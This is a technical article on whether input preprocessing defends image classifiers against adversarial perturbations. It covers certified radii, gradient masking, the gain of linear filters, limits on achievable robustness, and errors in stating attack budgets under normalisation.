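# Input preprocessing as a defence against adversarial examples: certified protection, hidden gradients and amplified perturbations

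## Adversarial perturbations, preprocessing and what a certificate promises

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda with an added pattern too faint for a person to notice. The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph a gibbon. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the classifier's confidence as 99.3%.

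Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to the large number of inputs. A linear unit in a network computes a weighted sum of n numbers. If an attacker raises each number with a positive weight by a small amount ε and lowers each number with a negative weight by ε, the sum increases by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the sum can change a lot even though no single number moves by more than ε.

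Almost every classifier preprocesses its input before the first learned layer, for example by resizing an image or rescaling its pixel values. Most of these steps exist for convenience, but since about 2017 researchers have also proposed preprocessing as a defence, in the hope that a well-chosen step will remove the attacker's pattern and leave the original image.

### The system f(g(x))

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write a classifier with preprocessing as f(g(x)), where x is the raw input, g is the preprocessor, and f is the learned network that classifies g's output. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the raw input, the network receives g(x+δ).

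For images, g usually consists of routine steps. Software first decodes a file into a grid of pixel values. The documentation for *resnet50*, a common image classifier in PyTorch, then lists four operations: resizing the image to 256 pixels (232 for a newer set of weights), cropping the central 224 by 224 square, rescaling the values to lie between 0 and 1, and normalising them. Normalising subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel (0.485, 0.456 and 0.406) and divides by a fixed standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). Rounding is also part of g. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) point out in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* that common image formats such as PNG and JPEG store each value in 8 bits, which leaves only the 256 levels 0, 1/255, 2/255 and so on up to 1.

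These steps change the units in which people state the size of a perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the size of the panda pattern as 0.007, and explained that this was the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, that bit is 1/255, or about 0.004, so readers need to know whether the 0.007 applies before or after the conversion. Athalye and colleagues state L-infinity distances (defined below) on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, now the usual convention for images. On that scale, 0.031 is about eight brightness levels.

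### Norms, attackers and projected gradient descent

A norm reduces the list of changes in a perturbation δ to a single number that measures its size. The two most common norms in the field are L-infinity, which is the largest absolute change, max |δᵢ|, and L2, which is the Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²). They can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. Changing all 150,528 values of an image by 8/255 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.031 and an L2 norm of about 12.2, whereas changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 in both.

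The norm ball of radius ε around x contains every input whose distance from x is at most ε. It is an ordinary ball under the L2 norm and a cube under the L-infinity norm. When the attacker may choose any raw input inside the ball, ε is the raw-space budget.

Norm balls only roughly capture which images look the same to a person. Mucsányi and colleagues note that shifting a picture by one pixel barely changes how it looks but can produce a huge L2 distance. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the norm-ball model is highly limited but defend it as a precise test. They argue that a system that fails against small perturbations in a norm ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, although passing the test gives no assurance about those attackers.

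The norm and the budget describe what an attacker can do. According to Carlini and colleagues, a full threat model also specifies the attacker's goal and knowledge. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and how the defence works, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, sometimes just the final label. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should assume a white-box attacker because, as in cryptography, designs leak and security should not depend on keeping them secret. A defender may still draw fresh random numbers for each input, provided the attacker is assumed to know their distribution.

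The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent. It starts from the loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier does on the correct label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows how each pixel value should move to make the loss grow. The attacker takes a small step α that way, pulls the result back to the nearest point of the ball if it has left it, and repeats. In the L-infinity version, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, one round reads

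x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign ∇ₓ Loss(x(t), y) ]

where Π is the pull back into the ball. (Despite the name, the procedure climbs the loss.) The panda needed only one such step, with no repetition, a shortcut that Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method. Neither method comes with any assurance of reaching the worst point in the ball, because the loss has many local peaks.

A gradient-based attack on f(g(x)) has to differentiate through g as well as f. In *GateDrain*, for example, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked a system in which a small classifier forwards uncertain images to a larger one, and tried to make the small classifier forward nearly every image. They ran 40 steps of size 1/255, differentiated through the deployed preprocessing, and projected back into a ball of radius 8/255 in raw pixel space.

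### Empirical and certified robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack within a stated budget. Authors also report an attack success rate, which *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines over only the inputs that the classifier initially gets right. Under this definition, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy and a 40% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 54%.

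The evidence for an empirical defence is that many known attacks on it failed. A better attack can only lower robust accuracy measured this way, so the figure is an upper estimate. It is also an average over many images. Jung and Szyller deliberately mislabelled 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and then trained a classifier on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. Perturbations of at most 8/255 restored the true label on 91.10% of the images whose wrong label the classifier had learned, compared with an ordinary attack success rate of 36.82%. The comparison is uneven because they chose images that were already close to a decision boundary and then trained the classifier on false labels for them. It does support the narrower point that a classifier with good average robustness can still be very weak on some images.

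A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation in the ball changes the answer on a given input. The radius of that ball is the certified radius. One family of methods tracks upper and lower bounds on every value as it passes through the network. Another, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most frequent answer, and a theorem then gives a radius that holds with high probability. Jung and Szyller distinguish certificates from claims of robust accuracy by what would refute them. One adversarial example inside a certified ball refutes the certificate, but a single adversarial example does not refute a claim of 54% robust accuracy, which already allows for failures on 46% of inputs.

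The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes certificates as rigorous but often conservative, so the proven radius may be far smaller than the distance at which the system fails. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at a given perturbation budget, is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

A certificate also holds only in the space where its ball lies, and a system with a preprocessor g has at least two such spaces, that of the raw inputs and that of the preprocessed ones. The attacker's perturbation enters before g. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) treats an attacker with access to the preprocessor's input, for instance through a compromised camera, as the more realistic case. Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that attackers often get even that far into a system, and would rather study stickers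 on road signs, which change the scene before the camera records it.

Suppose a proof covers every change of up to 0.10 in the numbers that reach the network, and the preprocessor g multiplies differences by four. A raw perturbation of 0.03 then reaches the network as 0.12, which the proof does not cover. A proof can also cover more than it needs to. If g rounds its output, no raw input can produce most of the points in the ball around g(x), so covering them adds no protection.

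Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, found an example in sound recognition. Audio classifiers commonly convert a waveform into log-mel features, a table of how much energy each frequency band holds over time. On a set of environmental sounds, 68.42% of clips were classified correctly and certified with a nonzero radius when noise was added to the features, compared with 65.53% when it was added to the waveform. The higher figure does not measure robustness to an attacker who alters the sound, because the conversion is nonlinear and cannot be undone, so a ball of features does not translate into any comparable ball of waveforms.

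A certificate can still cover a system that contains a preprocessor, but the proof has to treat f(g(x)) as one function and place its ball around the input x.

### Required budget, found distance and effective perturbation

Critics of preprocessing sometimes object that it amplifies the attacker's budget. The phrase is ambiguous, because three different quantities could be growing.

The required budget is the size of the smallest raw perturbation that changes the system's answer on a given input: the minimum of ‖δ‖ over all δ for which f(g(x+δ)) differs from f(g(x)). It is a fact about the system, whoever attacks it, and for large networks it is usually intractable to compute exactly. The found distance is the size of the perturbation that a particular attack comes up with. Any successful perturbation is at least as large as the smallest one, and a valid certificate excludes everything inside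 its radius, so for the same input and norm

certified radius ≤ required budget ≤ found distance.

The effective perturbation is the change that reaches the network, g(x+δ) − g(x). The gain of g is the largest ratio of the effective perturbation's size to the size of δ. Taken over all inputs, the gain is a Lipschitz constant, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines for any pair of norms on the input and output.

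A one-pixel example shows the difference between the raw change, the effective perturbation and the required budget. Suppose the pixel's value is 0.50 and the network answers "bright" if its input is at least 0.60 and "dark" otherwise. Without preprocessing, the required budget is 0.10. If a contrast step first doubles every distance from 0.50, a raw change of 0.05 becomes an effective perturbation of 0.10 and flips the answer, so the required budget halves to 0.05.

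If rounding to the nearest hundredth replaces the contrast step, a raw value of 0.595 rounds up to 0.60, so the required budget is 0.095, almost what it was at the start. But the rounded value is constant between jumps, so its gradient there is zero and projected gradient descent never leaves its starting point. An attacker who guesses instead might first succeed at 0.75, a distance of 0.25. The defence has more than doubled the distance the attack finds, even though the pixel is slightly easier to flip than before.

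So a step that enlarges the effective perturbation tends to lower the required budget, while a step that merely hinders an attack raises only the found distance. The first claim applies to systems with the same network. If the network behind the contrast step is retrained to switch at 0.70, the required budget returns to 0.10. With many pixels, both the size and the direction of the change matter. A preprocessor may enlarge differences that don't affect the network's answer while shrinking those that do, and then the required budget can rise even though the gain is above one.

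Gradient masking occurs when a system lacks gradients useful to an attacker although adversarial inputs still exist. Carlini and colleagues warn that it can make attacks fail without reducing the space of adversarial perturbations. Black-box attacks, which do not use the system's gradients directly, can fail similarly. Sitawarin and colleagues found that a standard black-box attack on an image classifier alone produced adversarial examples at a mean L2 distance of 3.7 from the original images. The distance rose to 28.5 when they added a step such as resizing or compression before the classifier. Attacks that took this step into account were as effective as they had been against the classifier alone, so most of the sevenfold increase arose because the original attack ignored it.

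### Two claims about preprocessing

The hopeful claim is that preprocessing can defend against adversarial examples, and that this defence can be certified. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested an early form of the claim experimentally. Its defence was meant to remove adversarial perturbations from images, keep enough information to classify them, and remain effective against an adversary with information about the defence. The stronger version of the claim is that, for some choices of g, one can prove that the prediction f(g(x)) stays the same throughout a ball around the raw input x. To show that the preprocessor helps, the proof should also cover more than could be proved without it.

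Sceptics claim that preprocessing masks gradients or amplifies perturbations. Some proponents of preprocessing were open about the masking. *FenceBox* (2020) advises that the preprocessing function g should usually be non-differentiable and non-invertible so that an adversary cannot obtain gradients. By then Athalye and colleagues had examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, not all of them preprocessors, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They attacked these seven by using a smooth substitute for the masking step when computing gradients, or by averaging gradients over random draws, and defeated six completely and one partly. Gu and colleagues later tested twelve preprocessing defences that need no retraining. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, beat all twelve, though they targeted the decision to forward an image,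 not its label.

Masking and amplification require different tests. If g only masks gradients, an adaptive attack should return the found distance to about its value without g. If g amplifies perturbations, the same network's required budget should fall below its value without g, so even a perfect attack on the bare network would overstate the perturbation an attacker needs once g is added. A single preprocessor can do both. With both the contrast step and the rounding in front of the one-pixel network, the required budget drops to about 0.05, but projected gradient descent finds no adversarial example.

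## How a fixed step changes the set of inputs the network can be shown

With a raw-space budget of ε, an attacker can send the preprocessor any point in the norm ball around x. The network then receives some member of the reachable set

S = { g(x+δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

The system f(g(·)) is robust at x within ε if and only if f gives the same answer on all of S, because S contains exactly the points that g produces from allowed perturbations of x. Points outside S do not affect robustness at x, even if they are close to g(x) and f misclassifies them.

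The rule concerns whether the answer stays the same, not whether it is right. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a classifier that is confidently wrong at x can still have a valid certificate there, which guarantees only that it gives the same wrong answer nearby.

Checking S directly is rarely feasible. If g rounds a single pixel of value 0.50 to the nearest hundredth and the budget is 0.02, S contains five values, and testing all five is a proof. An image with 150,528 such values has 5^150,528 combinations. Even without a preprocessor, verifying a network of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, exactly is NP-complete. Practical proofs therefore use a simpler set that contains S, and the simplest is a ball around g(x).

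### From the network's radius to the system's radius

Suppose f has a certified radius R at g(x), and g has gain L. Any raw perturbation smaller than R/L then satisfies

‖g(x+δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L·‖δ‖ < R,

so the network's answer does not change, and the system has a certified radius of R/L at x. In the earlier example of a proof that covers changes of up to 0.10 behind a preprocessor that multiplies differences by four, the system's radius is 0.025.

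Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, proved this rule for a network split into two parts. The first part served as g, and they added random noise to its output instead of to the image, because running only the second part repeatedly takes less computation. They built the first part from layers that preserve L2 distances, so L was 1 and the same radius applied to the image. On CIFAR-10, the time to certify one image fell from about 12 seconds to about 8, while performance fell by between 1.50% and 5.93%, depending on the noise level.

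L must use the same norms as R and the attacker's budget. If R is an L2 radius and the budget is in L-infinity, L must be the largest ratio of the L2 change after g to the L-infinity change before it.

Rescaling g does not improve the result. Zeng and colleagues note that any encoder with gain L can be split into a multiplication by L followed by an encoder with gain 1. If g doubles every value and the network's first layer halves them, R and L both double and R/L stays the same. So dividing by a standard deviation, as ordinary normalisation does, need not weaken a system whose network adjusts to it.

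### The margin certificate

For a network whose Lipschitz constant K is known, R follows from a single run of the network. Let F be the function that assigns a score to each class, let z = g(x), and let y be the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between that score and the runner-up. If K measures distances in the same p-norm at the input and the output, the certified radius is

R = ( F_y(z) − max F_j(z) ) / ( 2^(1/q) · K ), where j runs over the other classes and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

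To change the answer, an attacker has to close the margin between the winning score and a rival. Moving the network's input by a distance r moves the list of scores by at most K·r. In the L2 norm, the margin shrinks most when the winning score falls and the rival rises by K·r/√2 each. This reduces the margin by √2·K·r, so the denominator is √2·K. In L-infinity, both scores can move by the full K·r, so the denominator is 2K. In L1, the two movements can add up to at most K·r, so the denominator is K. Luo and colleagues prove the general case with Hölder's inequality.

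If K is 1 and the two highest scores are 3.1 and 2.4, the margin is 0.7 and the L2 radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. Adding a preprocessor with an L2 gain of 2 halves the radius for the whole system to about 0.25.

A useful K is hard to find. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper bound and takes little computation, but for an ordinary trained network the product is usually so large that the radius is tiny. Dot-product attention, the main component of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) add in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that even an exact K measures the network's greatest sensitivity over all inputs, which may be much higher than its sensitivity near x.

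Researchers therefore design networks in which K is small from the start and train them to produce large margins. The best CIFAR-10 network in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* had a clean accuracy of 87.0%. Its certified accuracy was 78.1% at an L2 radius of 36/255 (0.14) and 53.5% at 108/255 (0.42). *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extended the approach to networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this kind.

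### The gain of a linear step

Many preprocessors are linear, apart from a possible constant shift: g(x) = Ax + b for some matrix A. The effective perturbation is then Aδ, whatever the image. The gain from a p-norm to a q-norm is the operator norm of A,

‖A‖(p→q) = max ‖Aδ‖_q / ‖δ‖_p over all nonzero δ.

The L-infinity to L-infinity gain of A is the largest sum of absolute values in any of its rows. Each output is a weighted sum of pixels, and an attacker who can change every pixel by ε will choose the signs so that all the terms add up. The L2 to L2 gain is the largest singular value of A. For a filter that slides over the image and wraps around at the edges, this is the largest absolute value in the frequency response, which lists how much the filter multiplies each wave pattern.

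An averaging blur replaces each pixel with the mean of the 3×3 square around it. The nine weights of 1/9 add up to 1, so the L-infinity gain is 1. A uniform change in brightness passes through at full size, but a checkerboard of +ε and −ε shrinks ninefold because each square contains five pixels of one sign and four of the other. A gain of 1 means only that the blur never enlarges the biggest change, and the transfer rule doesn't account for the patterns the blur shrinks.

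A sharpening filter multiplies each pixel by 5 and subtracts its four direct neighbours. The absolute weights add up to 5 + 4 = 9, so the L-infinity gain is 9, and a checkerboard perturbation reaches this gain at every pixel. An attacker who can change each input pixel by up to 8/255 can change pixels in the sharpened image by up to 72/255, more than a quarter of the brightness range, if no later step clips the values. A uniform change in brightness keeps its original size, since 5 − 4 = 1.

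The orthonormal 8×8 cosine transform rewrites a block of 64 pixels as 64 coefficients, each the strength of one wave pattern. It preserves L2 length, so its L2 gain is 1. The first coefficient is the sum of all the pixels divided by 8. If the attacker raises every pixel by ε, this coefficient moves by 64ε/8 = 8ε. No coefficient can move further, because the 64 pixel weights that define each one have an L2 length of 1, so their absolute values add up to at most 8. The L-infinity gain is therefore 8.

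The cosine transform rotates the attacker's original cube of reachable inputs without changing its volume, so it does not make the attacker stronger in any ordinary sense. But an L-infinity certificate for the coefficients has to cover an axis-aligned cube that contains the rotated one. The sides of this cube are eight times as long, so in 64 dimensions its volume is 8⁶⁴ times as large. A network certified in L2 avoids this problem against an L2 attacker, because the reachable set is still a ball of radius ε after the rotation.

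### Why R/L can be too small

The R/L rule keeps only the worst direction. The exact preimage of the certified ball,

{ x′ : ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ < R },

contains every raw input that the network's certificate covers. Suppose a network behind the sharpening filter has an L-infinity radius of 0.18. The transfer rule gives 0.18/9 = 0.02, which is correct for the checkerboard, and for a linear g no larger ball around x fits inside the preimage. But the preimage also contains every uniform brightness change of less than 0.18, nine times the size. If g is a projection that discards some directions altogether, the preimage extends without limit along them.

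For a nonlinear g, the preimage can also contain a larger ball than R/L suggests, because the gain may come from inputs far from x. Take a tone curve that replaces a brightness x with √x. Its slope has no upper limit near black, so it has no finite gain and the transfer rule gives a radius of zero. At x = 0.5, however, a network radius of 0.10 covers every brightness from about 0.369 to 0.651, so the raw radius is 0.131. (Rounding has no finite gain either, since two almost equal values can round to different levels.)

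Any slack in R carries over even to the preimage, and the way one divides a system into g and f can create slack. Let f₀ be a network that classifies raw images well, let g be the sharpening filter without clipping, and let f be a network that first undoes the sharpening and then applies f₀. The system computes exactly what f₀ computes, so it has the same required budget on every image.

The filter's frequency response lies between 1 and 9, so undoing the filter never increases L2 distances, and the new network's Lipschitz constant is no larger than that of f₀. The margin certificate gives both networks the same L2 radius R. The transfer rule then divides R by 9, which reduces the system's certified radius to R/9 even though its behaviour has not changed.

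The averaging blur has a gain of only 1 but produces a more extreme result. On a 224 × 224 pixel image with wrap-around edges, it weakens one wave pattern by a factor of about 34,500 without quite removing it. A network that undoes the blur has to amplify that pattern by the same factor. The general bound on the network's Lipschitz constant grows by that factor too, and the certified radius shrinks accordingly. Zeng and colleagues identified this problem of very uneven singular values and chose distance-preserving layers partly to avoid it.

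### No fixed step raises the ceiling

If a network can undo g, then g cannot have made the classification problem any easier. More generally, for given data, norm and budget, no fixed g can raise the best robust accuracy that a function from raw inputs to labels can achieve. For every network f, the system f(g(·)) is itself such a function, so the best system of this form cannot beat the best function overall.

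An invertible g does not change the ceiling. For any classifier h on raw inputs, the network f = h(g⁻¹(·)) gives f(g(x)) = h(x). The gain of g does not affect the ceiling either, because in this argument f may be arbitrarily complicated or steep.

The highest possible robust accuracy depends on how close together the classes lie. If two inputs from different classes are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to their midpoint, where the classifier has to give a single answer, which is wrong for at least one of them. If a set of 200 images contains 30 such pairs that share no image, every classifier gets at least 30 images wrong under attack, and robust accuracy cannot exceed 85%.

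Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, generalises this pairing to probability distributions with optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. If two classes are equally common, every classifier has an error of at least (1 − T)/2 under attack, where T is the smallest fraction of one class's distribution that must make moves the attack model does not allow to turn it into the other's. The bound applies even to classifiers that make no mistakes on clean inputs, whereas many earlier theories derived adversarial examples from a classifier's ordinary errors.

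*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) had already derived limits that hold for every classifier, assuming that a smooth generative model produces the data. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the pairing approach to more than two classes, where conflicts can involve several images at once and the exact calculation becomes too computationally demanding to be practical.

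On standard image sets, the upper limit on robustness is high. In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) took 5,000 training images from each of two classes and built a graph linking any two images of different classes whose L2 balls overlap. The lowest possible loss stayed at zero up to a perturbation budget of about 3.0 for handwritten threes and sevens from MNIST, and about 4.0 for classes 3 and 7 of CIFAR-10 (cats and horses).

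Those budgets are many times larger than the radius of 0.42 at which the certified CIFAR-10 network above kept 53.5% accuracy. The comparison is rough, because that network had to distinguish ten classes on images it had not seen, and its certificates may understate its robustness. The bounds are also optimistic for new data, since they describe the best classifier for a fixed list of images and rose as the researchers added more. But even on the training images, adversarial training fell short of the optimum. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, it reached a cross-entropy loss of 0.451 at a budget of 5.0 (lower is better), compared with 0.401 for the optimum and 0.693 for random guessing.

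### When a step lowers the ceiling

A preprocessor that maps different inputs to the same output can create new conflicts. In *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023) work out the best performance any classifier can achieve on top of a fixed first step g. With g in place, two images of different classes conflict if the attacker can move each, within the budget, to raw inputs that g maps to the same point, even if those raw inputs differ.

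One of their examples can be read as a clipping step that replaces negative values with zero. Take u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5). Without clipping, the attacker needs an L2 budget of about 6.02, half the distance between them, to move both to the same point. With clipping, the attacker can move u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −5). Each move has length 5, and both results clip to (4, 0), so a budget of 5 is enough to make any classifier get at least one of the two wrong.

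For a linear g and an L2 attacker, the budget needed to create a conflict is half the distance between u and v, measured after removing the directions that g discards. This budget does not depend on how much g stretches or shrinks the remaining directions. The sharpening filter therefore leaves the ceiling unchanged despite its gain of 9, while a projection can lower it by discarding directions, even though its gain is only 1.

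*A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors* used the first layers of trained networks as g, but the same mathematics applies to a preprocessor. On MNIST, a first layer that reduced 784 pixels to 300 numbers raised the lowest achievable loss, and narrower layers raised it further. A linear convolutional layer, which produced more numbers than it received, did not raise it. A modified version of a standard gradient attack was far worse than a purpose-built search at finding cases where g loses the distinction between two classes, so a failed attack is weak evidence that g preserves it.

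### How a step can still help

The ceiling argument compares the best possible classifiers, which nobody deploys, so it does not rule out improving an already trained network with a fixed step. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) describes fixed steps that correct an adversarial input as one kind of test-time defence with this aim.

Suppose each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and x₂ is always 0. A badly trained network classifies inputs by the sign of x₁ + 10x₂. An L-infinity attacker can bring this sum to zero by changing both numbers by 1/11. If g sets x₂ to 0, the attacker has to change x₁ by 1, so the required budget rises elevenfold. A classifier that used only the sign of x₁ would have the same required budget without preprocessing. No choice of g can raise the required budget above 1, because a change of that size can move inputs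 from both classes to the same point.

A preprocessor might also make a robust classifier easier to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, if the inputs are bounded and a robust classifier exists, a number of training examples exponential in the input's dimension is enough to learn an accurate and robust one. A matching lower bound shows that some problems need that many. No realistic dataset is that large, so a robust classifier can exist even when there is too little data to learn one. In the two-number example, a designer who knows that x₂ is irrelevant can build that fact into g, so it doesn't have to be learned from data.

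This benefit depends on the designer being right that x₂ does not help to separate the classes. If it does help, discarding it lowers the best accuracy that the network behind g can reach, and more training data cannot make up the difference.

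## Normalisation, contrast scaling and whitening

Channel normalisation replaces each value x with (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the fixed mean and standard deviation of its colour channel. This scales a perturbation δ to δ/σ, so an L-infinity ball of radius ε around the raw image becomes a box around the normalised image, with a half-width of ε/σ in each channel. On CIFAR-10, σ is close to 0.25 in all three channels, so a budget of 8/255 becomes about 0.13 at the network's input. With the ImageNet constants, the same budget becomes 0.137, 0.140 and 0.139 for red, green and blue.

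The range of valid values grows by the same factor. In ImageNet's red channel, raw values from 0 to 1 become −2.12 to 2.25. A change of 8/255 becomes 0.137, which is 3.1% of the range both before and after normalisation.

The first learned layer can absorb the new scale. If it computes w·(x−μ)/σ + b, then a layer with weights w/σ and bias b − w·μ/σ gives the same output from the raw image. (If a convolutional network pads the edges with zeros, the equivalent raw network has to pad them with the mean colour.) An attacker needs the same perturbation budget against either system on every image, so this kind of normalisation does not by itself make a network more or less robust. It does not mask gradients either, because it only divides them by σ, which leaves their signs unchanged, and projected gradient descent in L-infinity uses only the signs.

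### When the scale matters

A network with frozen weights cannot adjust to a change in the scale of its inputs. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, found an accidental example of such a change. Optical flow networks estimate how far each point in a scene moves between two video frames. An earlier study had attacked several of them by pasting a patterned patch into both frames. For two of the networks, FlowNetC and FlowNet2, it had scaled the inputs to run from −1 to 1, whereas the networks' developers had trained them on values from 0 to 1 with each channel's mean subtracted. This doubled the contrast of everything the two networks received, including the patch.

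Schrodi and colleagues compared the two scalings. The table gives the average distance in pixels between the estimated and true motion when the patch is in its most damaging position.

| Network and input scaling | No attack | 102 × 102 patch | 153 × 153 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC, −1 to 1 | 14.52 | 94.51 | 197.00 |
| FlowNetC, as in training | 11.50 | 52.66 | 51.99 |
| FlowNet2, −1 to 1 | 11.82 | 27.59 | 43.14 |
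| FlowNet2, as in training | 10.07 | 12.40 | 13.36 |

The larger patch added 31.3 pixels of error to FlowNet2 with the wrong scaling and 3.3 with the right one. FlowNetC remained vulnerable with both scalings. The extra gain is probably not the whole explanation, because the wrong scaling also made both networks less accurate without any attack.

Scale also affects training procedures that penalise large weights. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Its training minimises ½‖w‖² plus a penalty for each example that lies too close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) shows that multiplying the inputs by a constant is equivalent to changing the strength of the weight penalty. If the inputs are divided by 0.25, weights a quarter as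 large have the same effect on the raw image, so the penalty on the raw-space weights falls to a sixteenth. The trained classifier may then have a narrower margin, which would let smaller perturbations change its output.

Making the penalty sixteen times as strong cancels this effect. Plain gradient descent depends on the scale even without a penalty, because dividing the inputs by 0.25 makes each update to the raw-space weights sixteen times as large.

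When a proof starts from the normalised image, its certified radius must be converted to apply to the raw image. Dividing by ImageNet's smallest standard deviation, 0.224, amplifies a perturbation about 4.5 times, so under the R/L rule a certified L2 radius of 0.50 around the normalised image guarantees only 0.11 around the raw one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) avoided this conversion by adding random noise to the raw image and making normalisation the first layer of the classifier, so its certified radii applied to raw images directly.

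*Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances* (2021), which also concerns training for large certified radii, left normalisation layers out of its networks because such layers often have large Lipschitz constants. However, removing a normalisation layer with fixed constants does not by itself make a system less sensitive, since the next layer can learn larger weights.

### Budgets in the wrong coordinates

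If an attack program receives images that are already normalised and applies a budget of 8/255 to them, the raw pixels change by less than that budget. On CIFAR-10, undoing the normalisation multiplies each change by about 0.25, so the raw pixels change by at most about 2/255. The resulting robust accuracy is measured at about a quarter of the stated budget, which makes the system look more robust than it is.

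Linear regression, which predicts a number y as a weighted sum β·x, allows an exact calculation of the error. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove that an attacker with a budget of δ in the p-norm can raise the squared prediction error to at most

( |y − β·x| + δ·‖β‖_q )², where 1/p + 1/q = 1,

and that some perturbation reaches this value. Dividing the inputs by σ and multiplying the weights by σ leaves every prediction unchanged, but it also multiplies ‖β‖ by σ. If E(x, β, δ) stands for the worst squared error, it follows that

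E(x/σ, σβ, δ) = E(x, β, σδ).

Scaling the inputs while keeping the budget fixed is therefore the same as rescaling the disturbance. With σ = 0.25, a budget of 8/255 on the scaled inputs is equivalent to 2/255 on the raw ones. If the budget δ is also scaled to δ/σ, the worst error does not change.

For example, if the weights are 2 and −1, the ordinary prediction error is 0.10 and the L-infinity budget is 0.03, the absolute weights add up to 3 and the worst squared error is (0.10 + 0.09)², or 0.0361. Dividing the inputs by 0.25 changes the equivalent weights to 0.5 and −0.25, so the same budget of 0.03 gives a worst squared error of only 0.0150. If the budget is also divided by 0.25, it becomes 0.12 and the worst squared error is 0.0361 again.

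The same identity affects conclusions about model size. Ribeiro and Schön studied models with an increasing number m of independent features, each with variance 1. Dividing the features by √m is a natural choice because it keeps the typical length of the input constant. But a fixed budget of 0.1 on the scaled features then corresponds to a raw budget of 1 for 100 features and 10 for 10,000. Under this scaling, the damage an L-infinity attacker could do kept growing as features were added. Without it, their estimates imply that the sum of the absolute weights levels off, so in this model the growth comes from the scaling.

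Ma (2026), in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, shows how to attack normalised images without changing the threat model. Ma's networks used chart images to predict whether the price of gold would rise or fall the next day. Ma defined the attack budget on raw pixels, divided both the budget and the step size by σ, and clipped the results to the normalised equivalents of 0 and 1. The networks deteriorated sharply at budgets of 1/255 or less, so a fourfold error in the budget could have changed the conclusion about their robustness.

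Clipping in the wrong coordinates causes the opposite error, making an attack look far stronger than it is. If an attack clips normalised ImageNet images to the range from 0 to 1, it restricts raw red values to between 0.485 and 0.714. The red value of a black pixel then moves by 0.485, more than fifteen times a budget of 8/255.

Published attacks have contained other budget errors. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent* (2025) describes attack code that let perturbations accumulate past their limit, a mistake discovered when an independent implementation gave inconsistent results. Undoing the normalisation of the final image and measuring its largest difference from the original would expose all of these errors.

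### Standardising each image separately

Some systems normalise each image with its own statistics, using g(x) = (x − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the values in x. A small perturbation that leaves m and s unchanged grows by a factor of 1/s. This factor is about 4 for an image with a standard deviation of 0.25 and about 20 for a hazy image with a standard deviation of 0.05.

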